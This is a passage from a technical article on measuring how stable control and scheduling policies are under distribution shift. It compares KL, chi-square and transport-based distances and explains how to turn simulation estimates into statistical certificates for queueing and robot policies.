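At a limit of 120, C is more stable but also more fragile. The fragility ranking changes at 118, so the two criteria disagree for every limit between 118 and 130, even though both start from the same target and measure shifts in the same way.

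The stability measure and fragility rank C and D differently because fragility also depends on how far a policy's average cost exceeds the limit. With a limit of 120, a shift of 0.89 nats can raise C's average cost to 140, an excess of 20 units, or 22.5 units per nat. D's worst ratio is 20 units per nat, when a shift of 0.5 nats raises its average cost to 130. The stability measure does not depend on the size of the excess, so it suits a limit that triggers a fixed penalty or a shutdown. Fragility suits a target where each additional unit of cost does more harm.

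A target can also be too generous to be useful. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026), which also starts from an acceptable target, finds that the minimum fragility is zero at any target high enough for some decision to meet it even in the worst case considered. Similarly, if every policy's highest possible cost is below the limit, all of them have infinite stability and the measure can't rank them.

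### Choosing the limit and reporting the result

The user should fix y before seeing any stability values and record where it came from. Otherwise, an analyst who prefers D can choose a limit of 135, one who prefers C can choose 125, and both can call their choice reasonable. If nobody can name a limit, the crossing is the most useful thing to report. The analyst can write, "C is more stable if you can tolerate an average of less than 130, and D if you can tolerate more," and leave the decision to the person who bears the consequences.

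Plotting the whole curve requires no new simulations and guards against a selective choice of range. Namkoong and colleagues recommend plotting stability over several thresholds even when the analyst has an exact one, and they suggest documenting any model that is stable only at some of them. The plot should start at the lowest average cost among the candidates, which would have been about 1,862 in the queueing study, and end where too few runs contribute to the estimate for it to be informative.

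Each curve also needs error bars, especially near the crossing. Suppose the analyst has 1,000 independent runs each of policies C and D. At a limit of 130, each stability estimate has a standard error of about 0.041 nats, and their difference has one of about 0.059. The gap between the true curves changes by λ_D − λ_C = 0.050 − 0.033 = 0.017 nats per unit of cost, so the crossing point has a standard error of about 0.059/0.017 ≈ 3.5 units and a 95% interval from about 123 to 137. With 100,000 runs of each policy, the interval shrinks to about 129.3 to 130.7. A user with a limit of 125 therefore can't safely rank the policies from 1,000 runs of each, but 100,000 are enough.

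The analyst can narrow the interval without more runs by simulating both policies with the same arrivals and job lengths. A morning with a high cost under C then usually has a high cost under D too, so much of the error cancels in the difference. If the two policies' values of exp(λR) have a correlation of 0.8 near the crossing, the standard error of the difference falls by more than half.

If the costs aren't normally distributed, the analyst can resample the runs in pairs, keeping the two policies' costs on the same arrivals together, and recompute both curves for each resample. The spread of the crossings gives an interval for the crossing point, and the share of resamples in which each policy leads at y shows how secure the ranking is. Like any bootstrap interval, this one will be too narrow if the simulations don't include the worst days. With more than two policies, the analyst has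 to correct for the number of comparisons.

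## Which shifts the measure covers

In the June 2024 version of the queueing study, the generalized cμ rule has a stability of 0.212 nats at an average-cost limit of 3,720.66. Changing the probabilities of the simulated runs by less than 0.212 nats cannot raise the rule's average cost to that limit. To apply this result, an engineer needs to know which changes in arrivals, staff and equipment are smaller than 0.212 nats.

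### Conditions the simulator never produces

The KL divergence is infinite whenever the real environment can produce something that the simulator can't, however similar the two are physically. If the simulator gives every routine job exactly 1 minute, the divergence is infinite for a real server that takes 1.001 minutes. If the simulator instead draws job lengths from an exponential distribution with an average of 1 minute, and the real lengths are exponential with an average of 2 minutes, the divergence is only 0.307 nats per job.

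Between these extremes, the distance depends on how random the simulator is. If job lengths are roughly normal with standard deviation s minutes, moving their average by 0.1 minutes gives a distance of 0.1²/(2s²) nats per job.

| Standard deviation of job lengths in the simulator | Shift per job if the average rises by 0.1 minutes |
|---|---|
| 0.2 minutes | 0.125 nats |
| 0.1 minutes | 0.5 nats |
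| 0.01 minutes | 50 nats |
| 0 | Infinite |

Whoever writes the simulator therefore decides what the stability measure covers, often without meaning to. Robotics engineers often add randomness on purpose, a practice called domain randomization. For example, they might draw the floor's friction uniformly between 0.4 and 0.6 for each run. If real floors have friction between 0.54 and 0.56, they cover a tenth of that range, so the shift to them has a distance of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Widening the range to between 0.2 and 1.0 puts more slippery and stickier floors at a finite distance, but it adds ln 4, or 1.4 nats, to the distance of the floors between 0.54 and 0.56. It also changes each policy's average cost and stability, so stability values are comparable only if they come from the same randomization.

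Namkoong and colleagues call the support restriction the main limitation of KL divergence, but they argue that it matters little in practice because the measure concerns only the cost, which often has a long, continuous range. This argument has some merit, because the bound on the average cost also holds if we measure the shift between the two distributions of cost and ignore what caused them. Suppose ordinary runs have exponential costs with an average of 1, and the real server breaks down in 1% of runs while the simulated one never does. Breakdown runs have exponential costs with an average of 6, so the KL divergence of their costs from ordinary costs is 6 − 1 − ln 6 = 3.2 nats. Because KL divergence is convex, mixing in 1% of these runs shifts the cost distribution by at most 0.032 nats, which is within the limit for a policy with a stability of 0.1 nats.

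However, the engineer would need to know what breakdowns cost to work this out, and could then calculate the new average directly (it is 1.05). The measure can remain meaningful after a new kind of failure, but this argument doesn't help an engineer judge whether a particular new failure keeps the divergence within 0.1 nats. If a breakdown costs more than any simulated run could, the divergence is infinite for the costs as well.

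### A small change at every step

Suppose jobs arrive as a Poisson process, which means that the gaps between them are independent and exponential, at an average of one per minute for 100 minutes. Now multiply the arrival rate by r. The number of arrivals has a Poisson distribution with mean 100r instead of 100. Given that number, the arrival times are spread over the run exactly as before, so the whole divergence comes from the number. With m expected arrivals it is

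m(r ln r − r + 1).

For a 20% rise, the divergence is 100 × (1.2 × 0.1823 − 0.2) = 1.88 nats, about nine times the cμ rule's stability. The divergence grows in proportion to the number of arrivals, so the same stability covers smaller rises as runs get longer.

| Expected arrivals per run | Size of a 20% rise | Largest rise within 0.212 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 nats | 21% |
| 100 | 1.9 nats | 6.6% |
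| 1,000 | 19 nats | 2.1% |

The rise in the middle row would be 7.0% with the stability of 0.236 nats from the December 2022 version. It is unclear which row is closest to the actual queueing study, because Namkoong and colleagues plot each job type's traffic intensity (its arrival rate divided by its service rate) but don't give the arrival rates. Their gaps between arrivals also aren't exponentially distributed, which would change the figures somewhat.

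A policy is guaranteed to survive rises up to these percentages, but it may survive much larger ones. Suppose a run's cost is the number of arrivals in the last 10 of the 100 minutes, and the limit is 12. The average cost is 10, so a uniform rise in arrivals must reach 20% to bring it to 12. The stability is only 0.19 nats, because the smallest shift that brings the average cost to 12 adds arrivals only in the last 10 minutes. A stability of 0.19 nats guarantees safety only for uniform rises of up to 6.2%.

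An engineer can avoid the accumulation by randomizing the arrival rate. Suppose the simulator picks a rate of 0.8, 1 or 1.2 at the start of each run, with equal probability. An environment in which the rate is always 1.2 is at most ln 3, or about 1.1 nats, away from the simulator, whether the run lasts 100 minutes or 1,000.

### Limiting the shift per step

Another remedy is to limit the shift in each random draw instead of the shift in the whole run. Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, considers a cost that depends on T independent draws from one distribution, such as the service times and arrival gaps of T customers. That distribution may move by up to η nats, but every draw must follow the same new distribution, and the draws must stay independent. These conditions make the worst case hard to compute exactly, so Lam derives an approximation for small η:

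highest average cost ≈ μ + √(2η · Var g(X)).

Here μ is the average cost under P, and g(x) adds up, over all T draws, the average cost given that this draw equals x. An analyst can estimate g by fixing one draw at x and simulating the others. Setting the right-hand side equal to y and solving for η gives a stability per draw of about

(y − μ)² / (2 Var g(X)),

which is the normal formula with g in place of the cost.

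If each minute's arrivals count as one draw in the example with the last 10 minutes, then g(x) is 10x plus a constant, its variance is 100, and the formula gives 4/200 = 0.02 nats per minute. The exact value is 0.0188, which corresponds to a 20% rise in every minute. Limiting the shift per draw therefore gives the right answer for a uniform rise, whereas reweighting whole runs gives 6.2%.

A drawback of Lam's neighbourhood is that it excludes shifts that introduce new correlations. Suppose a run consists of two fair coin tosses and has cost 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is 0.5. Biasing both coins to 60% heads is a shift of 0.02 nats per toss and raises the average only to 0.52. A shift of the same total size, 0.04 nats, can raise it to 0.64 by correlating the tosses. Lam's theorem excludes this example because neither toss affects the average cost on its own, so g is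 constant. The same problem occurs in milder form in queues, where long jobs do more harm when they arrive in bursts.

Robust reinforcement learning also limits the shift per step, but it lets the change differ from one situation to another. Its usual model is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, give each pair of state and action its own limit of δ nats. They work with rewards. In terms of costs, the worst-case cost of taking action a in state s is

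C(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ · inf over θ > 0 of (δ + ln E[exp(θV(s′))]) / θ,

where c is the immediate cost, s′ is the next state, V(s′) is the worst-case cost of the best action there, and γ is a discount factor that gives later costs less weight. The last part is the formula for the worst-case mean cost, applied afresh at every step.

Over 100 steps, these limits allow a total shift of up to 100δ nats. The limit applies to each state separately, so the environment can be as bad as the limit allows in every state at once. Large limits therefore make the model extremely pessimistic. If the least likely transition has probability p, moving all the probability onto it takes ln(1/p) nats, or 4.6 nats for p = 0.01. Wang and colleagues prove that once δ reaches this value, the problem becomes avoiding the worst possible path. The nominal probabilities then only determine which transitions are possible.

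The right neighbourhood depends on how long the change lasts. A slower machine or a busier town affects every step, so a limit on each step describes it better. Reweighting whole runs suits a change in how often bad days occur. It is also the only option for an analyst who has just the total cost of each run, because the other methods need the individual draws or transitions.

### Shifts in chosen variables only

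The correction for policies that act at random also applies when the analyst is confident that some parts of the environment won't change. Let Z contain the variables that may shift, and assume that everything else keeps its distribution given Z. The analyst replaces each run's cost with r(Z), the average cost given Z, and the resulting stability is again at least I_y. Lam uses the same replacement when only one source of randomness is in doubt.

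The choice of Z can determine which policy ranks first. Suppose policies E and F both have an average cost of 15. Each cost is the sum of two independent normal parts, one from arrivals and one from job lengths. The arrivals part has a standard deviation of 8 for E and 6 for F, and the job-length part has a standard deviation of 6 for E and 8 for F. Both total costs therefore have a standard deviation of 10. At a limit of 20, the stabilities in nats are as follows.

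| What may shift | Policy E | Policy F |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Arrivals only | 0.195 | 0.347 |
| Job lengths only | 0.347 | 0.195 |

F is the better choice if arrivals are the concern, and E is better if job lengths are. The full measure doesn't distinguish between them. But an analyst who restricts the measure to arrivals will pick F, which is the more fragile policy if jobs get longer, despite its reassuring score. Namkoong and colleagues chose the variables by hand in their health-survey study and leave a principled method for selecting Z to future research. Until there is one, it seems wise to report the full measure alongside any restricted one.

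Estimating r(Z) adds error. If the analyst averages 10 replays of each set of arrivals, with fresh job lengths each time, some noise from the job lengths remains, and policy E's estimated stability to arrivals is about 0.185 instead of 0.195. This error is conservative because it understates stability. A regression that predicts the cost from Z can overstate stability, since a fit that is too smooth misses some of the variation in r(Z).

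### Measuring the shift with chi-square

The chi-square divergence, Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ, also measures how far Q departs from P, and it leads to a simpler formula. Let Lᵢ = qᵢ/pᵢ be the factor by which outcome i's probability changes. The divergence is then the average of (L − 1)² under P. Since L averages 1, the rise in the average cost is

E_Q[R] − μ = E_P[(L − 1)(R − μ)],

which by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality is at most the standard deviation of R times the square root of the divergence. Reaching the limit therefore takes a chi-square divergence of at least

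(y − μ)² / variance of R.

Equality holds for L = 1 + (y − μ)(R − μ)/variance, as long as this factor is not negative for any cost. For policy A at a limit of 20, the formula gives a shift size of 25/106.2 = 0.24, and the factors range from 0.67 for the lowest-cost day to 2.18 for the highest-cost day. Above a limit of about 30.2, the lowest-cost day's factor would be negative. The smallest shift then replaces any such factor with zero, and its size is larger than the formula's value.

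When the formula applies, the chi-square version ranks policies only by the number of standard deviations between the average and the limit, but it handles heavy tails better than the KL version. In the earlier server example, the cost is the square of a job's time in the system, with an average of 2 and a variance of 20. At a limit of 4, the server's KL stability is zero, although an estimate from 100,000 simulated jobs would be about 0.05 nats. Its chi-square stability is 4/20 = 0.2, and the estimate from 100,000 jobs has a standard error of about 0.008. Chi-square penalizes huge increases in tiny probabilities much more heavily than KL does, so the extremely rare outcomes that drove the KL measure to zero no longer help a small shift reach the limit.

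Long runs are a greater problem for chi-square than for KL divergence, because KL divergences add over independent draws, while the values of one plus the chi-square divergence multiply. A 20% rise in Poisson arrivals has a chi-square divergence of about 54 over 100 expected arrivals and nearly 3,000 over 200.

In the June 2024 version of their paper, Namkoong and colleagues derive dual formulas for a family of divergences that includes chi-square. They conjecture that the choice of distance matters less for stability than for methods that fix the size of the shift, because stability concerns a single variable, the cost. This seems doubtful, because for a given deterministic policy and distance, the stability and the worst-case mean cost are inverses, so the choice should matter equally for both. The choice of distance can also change which policy ranks as more stable. At a limit of 20, a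 policy with normal costs, a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 10.8 has a KL stability of 0.107, compared with 0.097 for policy A. Under chi-square the order reverses, with 0.22 for the normal-cost policy and 0.24 for policy A.

### Moving outcomes instead of reweighting them

Optimal transport measures a shift by how far outcomes have to move. The Wasserstein distance between P and Q is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn P into Q. It stays finite outside the support of P, so a server that takes 1.001 minutes instead of 1 is only 0.001 minutes per job away. (The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves, also stays finite there.)

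When this distance is applied to the costs themselves and costs have no upper limit, the stability is y − μ, so the measure ranks policies by their average cost alone. Raising the average from μ to y requires moving the costs by at least y − μ on average, and adding y − μ to every cost achieves that minimum.

The distance is useful only if it applies to the records of outside randomness, such as arrival times and job lengths. The analyst then has to know what the policy would cost on records that the simulator never drew. A simulator that accepts altered records as input can provide this, but a file of costs can't. If moving a record by one unit never changes the cost by more than K, a shift has to move the records by at least (y − μ)/K on average to raise the mean cost from μ to the limit y.

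Scheduling policies may have no such K. Suppose an urgent job is waiting and a routine job arrives at about the moment the server becomes free. If the routine job arrives just before that moment, the cμ rule serves it first, and the average cost is about 16. If it arrives just after, the server has already started the urgent job, and the average cost is about 17. An arbitrarily small change to the record therefore changes the cost by about 1. The analyst also has to decide how many seconds of delay equal, say, one extra job, and the result depends on that choice.

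Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, combine moving data points with reweighting them. Their paper is about prediction models, and they cite evidence that models robust to reweighting can still be vulnerable to corrupted data. Applied to control, their criterion works as follows.

1. Every simulated record ω̂ starts with weight 1.
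2. The shift may move it to a new record ω and change its weight to w, provided that the weights still average 1.
3. The price for this record is θ₁ · w · d(ω, ω̂) + θ₂ · (w ln w − w + 1), where d is a distance that the analyst chooses.
4. The stability is the lowest average price at which the weighted average cost reaches y.

The analyst sets θ₁ and θ₂ so that 1/θ₁ + 1/θ₂ equals a fixed constant, here 1. If θ₁ is infinite, nothing can move, and the criterion becomes I_y. If θ₂ is infinite, the weights can't change. The dual formula is

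sup over h ≥ 0 of { hy − θ₂ ln E_P[exp(r_h(ω̂)/θ₂)] }, with r_h(ω̂) = max over ω of { hR(ω) − θ₁d(ω, ω̂) }.

The worst-case environment first moves each record to the ω that attains this maximum, and then tilts the weights in proportion to exp(r_h/θ₂).

A simple case shows how the two parts combine. Let the cost be μ plus a normal disturbance with standard deviation s, and let d be the squared distance between disturbances. The dual formula then gives (y − μ)²/(1/θ₁ + 2s²/θ₂). The table uses a limit y that is 5 units above the average cost μ. Values are comparable only within a column, because each column uses different weights θ₁ and θ₂.

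| Standard deviation s | Reweighting only (θ₂ = 1) | Moving only (θ₁ = 1) | Both (θ₁ = θ₂ = 2) | Part of the rise due to moving, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.125 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.02 of 5 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 25 | 16.7 | 1.7 of 5 |
| 0 | Infinite | 25 | 50 | 5 of 5 |

The combined criterion relies almost entirely on reweighting when the simulator is very random and entirely on moving when the simulator is deterministic. In the deterministic case, the criterion is finite even where I_y is infinite.

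The combined criterion can also separate policies with identical simulation costs, such as the robot policies GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA. When the cost is 0 or 1, the criterion of Blanchet and colleagues also depends on the smallest change to each record that would turn a success into a failure, which may differ between the two policies. The main difficulty is finding that change. For prediction models with piecewise linear losses, Blanchet and colleagues reduce the whole problem to a convex program that standard software can solve. But the inner maximization is already difficult for a neural network, and it would be harder still for a policy that acts hundreds of times in a physics simulator.

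### Shifts that the controller causes

Everything so far assumes that a change in the environment is the same size for every policy. This is true for a change in arrivals that don't depend on the policy, but it can be false when the simulator's physics are wrong.

For example, suppose a simulator models a device's position x as x′ = x + u + w, where u is the control input and w is standard normal noise. The controller sets u = −kx to push the device back towards zero. The real device drifts outwards, so that x′ = 1.1x + u + w. An observer who trusted the simulator would conclude that the noise was w + 0.1x. This apparent noise depends on x, which depends on the controller. The shift at each step, in nats, is the average of (0.1x)²/2.

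| Controller | Variance of x, simulated | Variance of x, real | Shift over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm (k = 0.5) | 1.33 | 1.56 | 0.8 nats |
| Gentle (k = 0.2) | 2.78 | 5.26 | 2.6 nats |

The gentle controller lets the device drift further from zero, so the same error in the physics produces a shift more than three times as large as it does under the firm controller. The gentle controller could therefore have twice the stability of the firm one and still be the only one to exceed its limit.

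*Data-Driven Distributionally Robust System Level Synthesis* (Micheli, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) addresses this problem for linear systems with noise. It separates model mismatch, the error in the equations of motion, from uncertainty about the distribution of the disturbances. But in practice, engineers recover past disturbances by subtracting the model's prediction from the recorded motion, so an error in the model also distorts the disturbance data.

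Micheli and colleagues design the controller against all distributions within a Wasserstein ball around the predicted distribution of states and inputs. Feedback changes that distribution, so they let the ball's centre and radius depend on the controller. The method needs a known bound on the error in the equations and doesn't directly apply to a neural network or a scheduling rule. An engineer with such a policy can still perturb the simulator's equations within plausible bounds, rerun each candidate policy and compare the average costs.

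People who respond to a policy can cause the same problem. If a clinic sees routine cases first, some patients will describe urgent problems as routine. The resulting change in arrivals depends on the clinic's rule, so two rules with equal stability may cause shifts of very different sizes.

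## Turning an estimate into a certificate

By the definition of the stability measure I_y, if D(Q‖P) is less than I_y(P), the average cost under Q is below y. This guarantee applies to the true I_y, but an analyst has only an estimate, which tends to be too high. The convergence rates that Namkoong and colleagues prove don't provide a margin of error for that estimate.

A certificate needs four further ingredients:

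1. A lower confidence bound L, computed from the runs, that is at most I_y with a chosen probability such as 95%.
2. Independent runs, all drawn from P.
3. A simulator that reproduces the present environment, or an allowance for its errors.
4. A limit ρ on the real shift, with ρ smaller than L.

The 95% accounts only for random variation in the simulated draws. It is not the probability that the real shift is smaller than ρ, which no number of simulated runs can establish.

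Independence is easy to lose by accident. If a scripting error reuses each random seed ten times, 10,000 runs contain only 1,000 independent ones. The stated confidence also no longer holds if an analyst keeps adding runs until L passes a target, because the stopping point then depends on random variation in the results.

The simulator's own errors can increase the total shift by more than their size, because KL divergences don't add up the way distances do. Suppose costs are normal with a fixed spread, today's hospital is 0.05 nats from the simulator, and next year's hospital is 0.05 nats from today's, in the same direction. Next year's hospital is then 0.2 nats from the simulator, twice the sum of the two gaps. For other distributions the total can be arbitrarily large. The limit ρ therefore has to describe the gap between the simulator and the future environment directly.

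### A lower bound for bounded costs

The dual formula takes the highest value of λy − ln M(λ) over all λ, so any single λ ≥ 0 gives

I_y ≥ λy − ln M(λ).

To bound I_y from below, the analyst only has to bound the average M(λ) = E[exp(λR)] from above. This takes four steps if every cost lies between 0 and b.

1. Simulate a pilot batch of runs and use it to choose λ.
2. Simulate a fresh test batch of n runs and compute M̂, the average of exp(λR) over it.
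3. Add the margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of bounded independent values can stray from its expectation: U = M̂ + (exp(λb) − 1) × √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).
4. Report L = λy − ln U, or zero if this is negative.

With probability at least 1 − δ, M(λ) is no higher than U, and L is then no higher than I_y.

Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.5, we choose λ = 3 from the pilot batch, and the average of exp(3R) over a test batch of 10,000 runs is 2.0. The uncorrected value is 3 × 0.5 − ln 2.0 = 0.81 nats. For 95% confidence, the square-root term is 0.0122 and the range of exp(3R) is 19.1, so the margin is 0.0122 × 19.1 = 0.23 and U is 2.23. The lower bound is therefore 1.5 − ln 2.23 = 0.70 nats. If the 10,000 runs were 1,000 runs each repeated ten times, the correct bound would be 0.49 nats.

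The analyst chooses λ on the pilot batch, because choosing it on the test batch would bring back part of the plug-in estimator's upward bias. A poor choice from the pilot batch can lower L but leaves it valid. Since the margin grows with exp(λb), the best λ is usually somewhat below the one the plug-in estimator would pick. A sensible rule is to choose the λ that would have given the highest L on the pilot batch.

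U doesn't depend on y, so one test batch gives a valid lower bound at every cost limit simultaneously. The same batch also bounds the worst-case mean cost by (ρ + ln U)/λ for every ρ. In the example, the mean cost stays below 0.37 for every shift of up to 0.3 nats.

Hoeffding's 1963 paper also contains a sharper inequality that accounts for how close the sampled average is to the bottom of its range. It raises the bound in the example from 0.70 to about 0.75 with no further assumptions, but requires solving a small equation numerically.

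### The price of a high maximum cost

Costs between 0 and 1 are a favourable case. In the queueing study of Namkoong and colleagues, one job can cost up to 60,000, while an average run under the generalized cμ rule costs about 1,929. Suppose the analyst caps each run's total at 60,000 and has a test batch of 100,000 runs. With the figures from the study's June 2024 version and a normal approximation to ln M(λ), the highest L the analyst could hope for is roughly 0.03 nats, or 0.09 with the sharper inequality, compared with an estimate of 0.212. Almost all of this gap arises because the sample can't rule out that a few runs in 100,000 cost close to the cap.

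The cap also changes what the certificate covers, because L now applies to the average capped cost. A run that cost ten million counts as 60,000, so the cap hides the severity of the runs that a safety engineer worries about.

Bounding the average cost from a finite number of runs requires some prior limit on high costs. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) explains that without such a limit, a small probability of a large enough cost can push the true average above any claimed bound, while the runs will probably look normal.

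### Bounding the cost directly

Vincent and colleagues skip I_y and bound the cost directly. They treat the simulator as a random number generator that outputs one cost per run, so their bounds apply equally to a two-wheeled cart and a robot hand. They assume that the simulator exactly represents the conditions of use and that the runs are independent. Each bound below holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and ε stands for √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

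| Quantity | Upper bound from n runs | Needs a known maximum cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile at level τ | The k-th lowest cost, for the smallest k at which a binomial variable (n trials, probability τ) is at most k − 1 with probability 1 − δ or more | No |
| Average | The sample average after moving a share ε of the probability from the lowest costs to the maximum | Yes |
| CVaR, worst 1 − τ | The average of the worst 1 − τ after the same move | Yes |
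| Failure probability | The highest probability at which so few failures would still occur with probability δ or more | No |

For 100 runs, τ = 0.7 and 80% confidence, the quantile bound is the 75th lowest cost. Bounding the 99% quantile at 95% confidence takes at least 299 runs, and with exactly 299 the bound is the highest cost in the sample.

The bound on the average is much looser. Policies A and B each averaged 15 over ten runs. If no day can cost more than 50, then at 80% confidence ε is 0.28, and the bound moves more than a quarter of the probability to a cost of 50. This gives bounds of 26.7 for policy A and 25.3 for policy B. With only ten runs, the unknown part of the distribution nearly hides the difference between the policies.

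Vincent and colleagues tested the bounds on robots simulated in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They used a two-legged runner for the quantile, a four-legged "Ant" for the average and the failure probability, and a swimmer for CVaR. They computed each bound 1,000 times, using 100 new runs each time, at 80% confidence and τ = 0.7, and compared it with a value from 10,000 runs. All four bounds held at least 80% of the time. The bounds on the quantile and failure probability were tight, while those on the average and CVaR were somewhat loose. The plans were only 20 steps long, and only the robots' starting positions were random, so the experiment tests the statistics more than the robotics.

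The bounds can also be turned into a pass-or-fail test. In one experiment, a plan had to keep the Ant's torso within a set height range with a probability of at least 70%. With ten runs and 80% confidence, a plan passes if at most one run fails. A plan that stays in range in only 70% of runs has a 15% chance of passing, which is within the 20% limit on false approvals. But the test also often rejects good plans. A plan that stays in range in 80% of runs has only a 38% chance of passing. In the experiment, the pass rates of 20 random plans closely followed the theoretical curve.

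### When real and simulated costs differ

Such bounds can be correct for the simulator but badly wrong elsewhere. The robot policy GR00T-N1.7 failed in 10 of 200 runs without disturbance. If those runs were independent draws, the upper bound on its failure probability would be about 8% at 95% confidence. Under disturbance, the policy failed in 43% of runs.

Vincent and colleagues measure this kind of mismatch with the one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, α, which is the largest amount by which the probability of exceeding any cost level is higher in reality than in the simulator. They derive how much confidence each bound retains at a given α, and how far to widen the bound to restore the lost confidence. For the quantile, they bound the quantile at level τ + α instead of τ. The table continues the example with 100 runs, τ = 0.7 and a required confidence of 80%.

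| Distance α | Guaranteed confidence without widening | Cost that serves as the widened bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 75th lowest |
| 0.05 | 45% | 80th lowest |
| 0.10 | 9% | 84th lowest |

More runs make the unwidened bound more fragile. With 10,000 runs, a distance of 0.01 reduces its guaranteed confidence to 9%, because the bound is so close to the simulated quantile that a small shift moves the real quantile past it. Vincent and colleagues warn against using a deliberately imprecise bound as protection and recommend widening a precise one by a stated α.

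For the average, widening means moving a share ε + α of the probability to the maximum cost. Unlike KL divergence, this allows for real costs that the simulator never produces, as long as they stay below that maximum. If a breakdown happens in 1% of real runs and never in simulation, it adds at most 0.01 to α, and the engineer doesn't need to know what a breakdown costs.

We can also solve the widened bound for the smallest α at which the average reaches a given limit. If we again treat the ten runs as the whole distribution, with a maximum of 50 and a limit of 20, this α is 0.12 for policy A and 0.14 for policy B. Under KL divergence, B's stability at this limit was infinite. The finite value is more believable, though it depends heavily on the assumed maximum.

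The two measures of shift convert poorly into each other. By Pinsker's inequality, a shift of ρ nats gives an α of at most √(ρ/2), so α could be as high as 0.1 for a shift of 0.02 nats and 0.32 for 0.2 nats. Moving 32% of the probability to the maximum cost makes most bounds useless. The lower bound on I_y is better for someone who can limit the shift in nats, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov version is better for someone who can limit how often costs get worse.

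Vincent and colleagues tested their theory by building bounds from one simulator and checking them on another with a different spread of starting positions. The quantile bound for the two-legged runner always held at least as often as predicted. For the Ant, they widened the failure bound by 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, and it kept its 80% confidence whenever the actual increase in failure rate was no larger than the amount added. Because both "real" environments were simulated, the researchers could measure the shift, which an engineer with a physical robot usually can't.

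### Choosing the best of several policies

If an analyst bounds 20 policies and picks the one with the lowest bound, that bound is likely to be too low. Vincent and colleagues explain this with a set of identical policies, whose bounds differ only by chance, so the lowest bound comes from the luckiest batch of runs. If each of m bounds holds with probability 1 − δ, the guarantee for the chosen policy falls to (1 − δ)^m, which is about 1% for 20 bounds that each hold with 80% probability.

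Their correction, known as the Šidák correction, is to compute each bound at the higher confidence (1 − δ)^(1/m). For 20 policies and an overall confidence of 80%, each bound needs 98.9% confidence. With 30 runs per policy, the bound on the 70% quantile is then the 27th lowest cost instead of the 24th.

The test used a simulated Shadow Hand, a robot hand with 20 degrees of freedom that had to turn an egg-shaped object. The object's density and friction varied from run to run. Each of the 20 candidate plans had 30 runs, and the whole selection was repeated 500 times. Without the correction, the winning plan's bound was below its true quantile more than 20% of the time. With the correction, the error rate stayed within the guaranteed 20%.

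Simulating all policies with the same random seeds makes comparisons between them more precise, but it also makes their bounds dependent, so the Šidák formula no longer applies. The analyst then has to use the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of policies. In the Shadow Hand example, this raises the required confidence per policy from 98.9% to 99%, and the bound is still the 27th lowest cost.

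Alternatively, an analyst can rank all the policies by their estimated stability on the pilot batch, pick one, and compute L for that policy alone on the test batch. No correction is necessary, because the choice didn't depend on the test batch. This saves runs when there are many candidates, but it certifies only the chosen policy. If that policy fails, trying the runner-up counts as a second attempt.

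### How large could the real shift be?

So far we have assumed that someone supplies ρ and α. Vincent and colleagues concede that specifying α "may be challenging", and the choice of α is the weakest part of most certificates of this kind.

Data from the new environment are of limited help. Without further assumptions, no finite sample can bound a KL divergence from above, because it can't exclude a rare event that is impossible in the simulator, and one such event makes the divergence infinite. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between costs is easier to bound, but even if 100 real runs match the simulated costs perfectly, they only show with 95% confidence that α is below 0.12. The same 100 runs can also be used to bound the policy's real cost directly, without the simulator.

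Real data are more useful when they record conditions that don't depend on the policy, because the same records then apply to every candidate policy. Suppose the simulator assumes Poisson arrivals with an average of 100 per day, and 50 days of records from the new site average 105. The best estimate of the shift is 0.12 nats per day. A 95% interval for the true average runs from about 102 to 108, so the shift could be as large as 0.30 nats. A certified stability of 0.2 nats is therefore not enough, even though it exceeds the best estimate. If the stability bound and the limit on the shift each hold with 95% confidence, the whole certificate holds with at least 90% confidence.

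This calculation works only because the Poisson model reduces the unknown environment to one number. If arrivals at the new site come in bursts, the real divergence may be far higher than 0.30 nats, even if the daily average is the same.

Without data, the engineer can start from a model of the change. If a manager is confident that demand will grow by at most 5%, with nothing else changing, the engineer can convert this to a bound of 0.12 nats for a day with 100 expected arrivals. The certificate then depends on the manager's confidence, and writing "at most 5% more arrivals" beside the number of nats lets others challenge that assumption.

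### Limiting how much the policy changes

The controller itself causes some shifts, which its designer can limit. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that rely on an imperfect learned model of a machine. The controller picks actions that the model predicts will keep the machine safe, with an extra margin for the model's error. To set the margin, engineers run the machine, record the largest model error in each run, and take roughly the 90% quantile of these errors. This is conformal prediction, a rank-based method closely related to the quantile bound above.

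The new margin changes the controller, which takes the machine to other states and uses other actions, where the model's error may be larger than the errors used to set the margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct an example in which the learned model has the direction of the control wrong. The machine is safe while its position x is not negative. The model predicts that a positive input u increases x, but x actually changes at the rate −(1 + x)u. An initial controller that always applies a negative input is safe, because x only grows. The engineers then record the errors and add the margin. The new controller, which is meant to be more cautious, applies a positive input to move x away from zero, and this drives x below zero in every run.

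Their remedy is to limit how much the error can grow when the controller changes. Let q be the quantile of the errors under the old controller. The new margin must satisfy

new margin ≥ q + κ × |new margin − old margin|,

where κ limits how much the largest error in a run can change per unit of change in the margin. With κ = 0.3, an old margin of 2 and a measured q of 1, the margin may fall only to 1.23. If the old margin is 1 and q is 2, it must rise to 2.43. The engineers then collect new runs and repeat. Each update carries a guarantee that, with high confidence over the recorded runs, the next run is safe with a probability of at least 90%. If κ is below 1/3, the margins settle close to a fixed value, up to sampling error.

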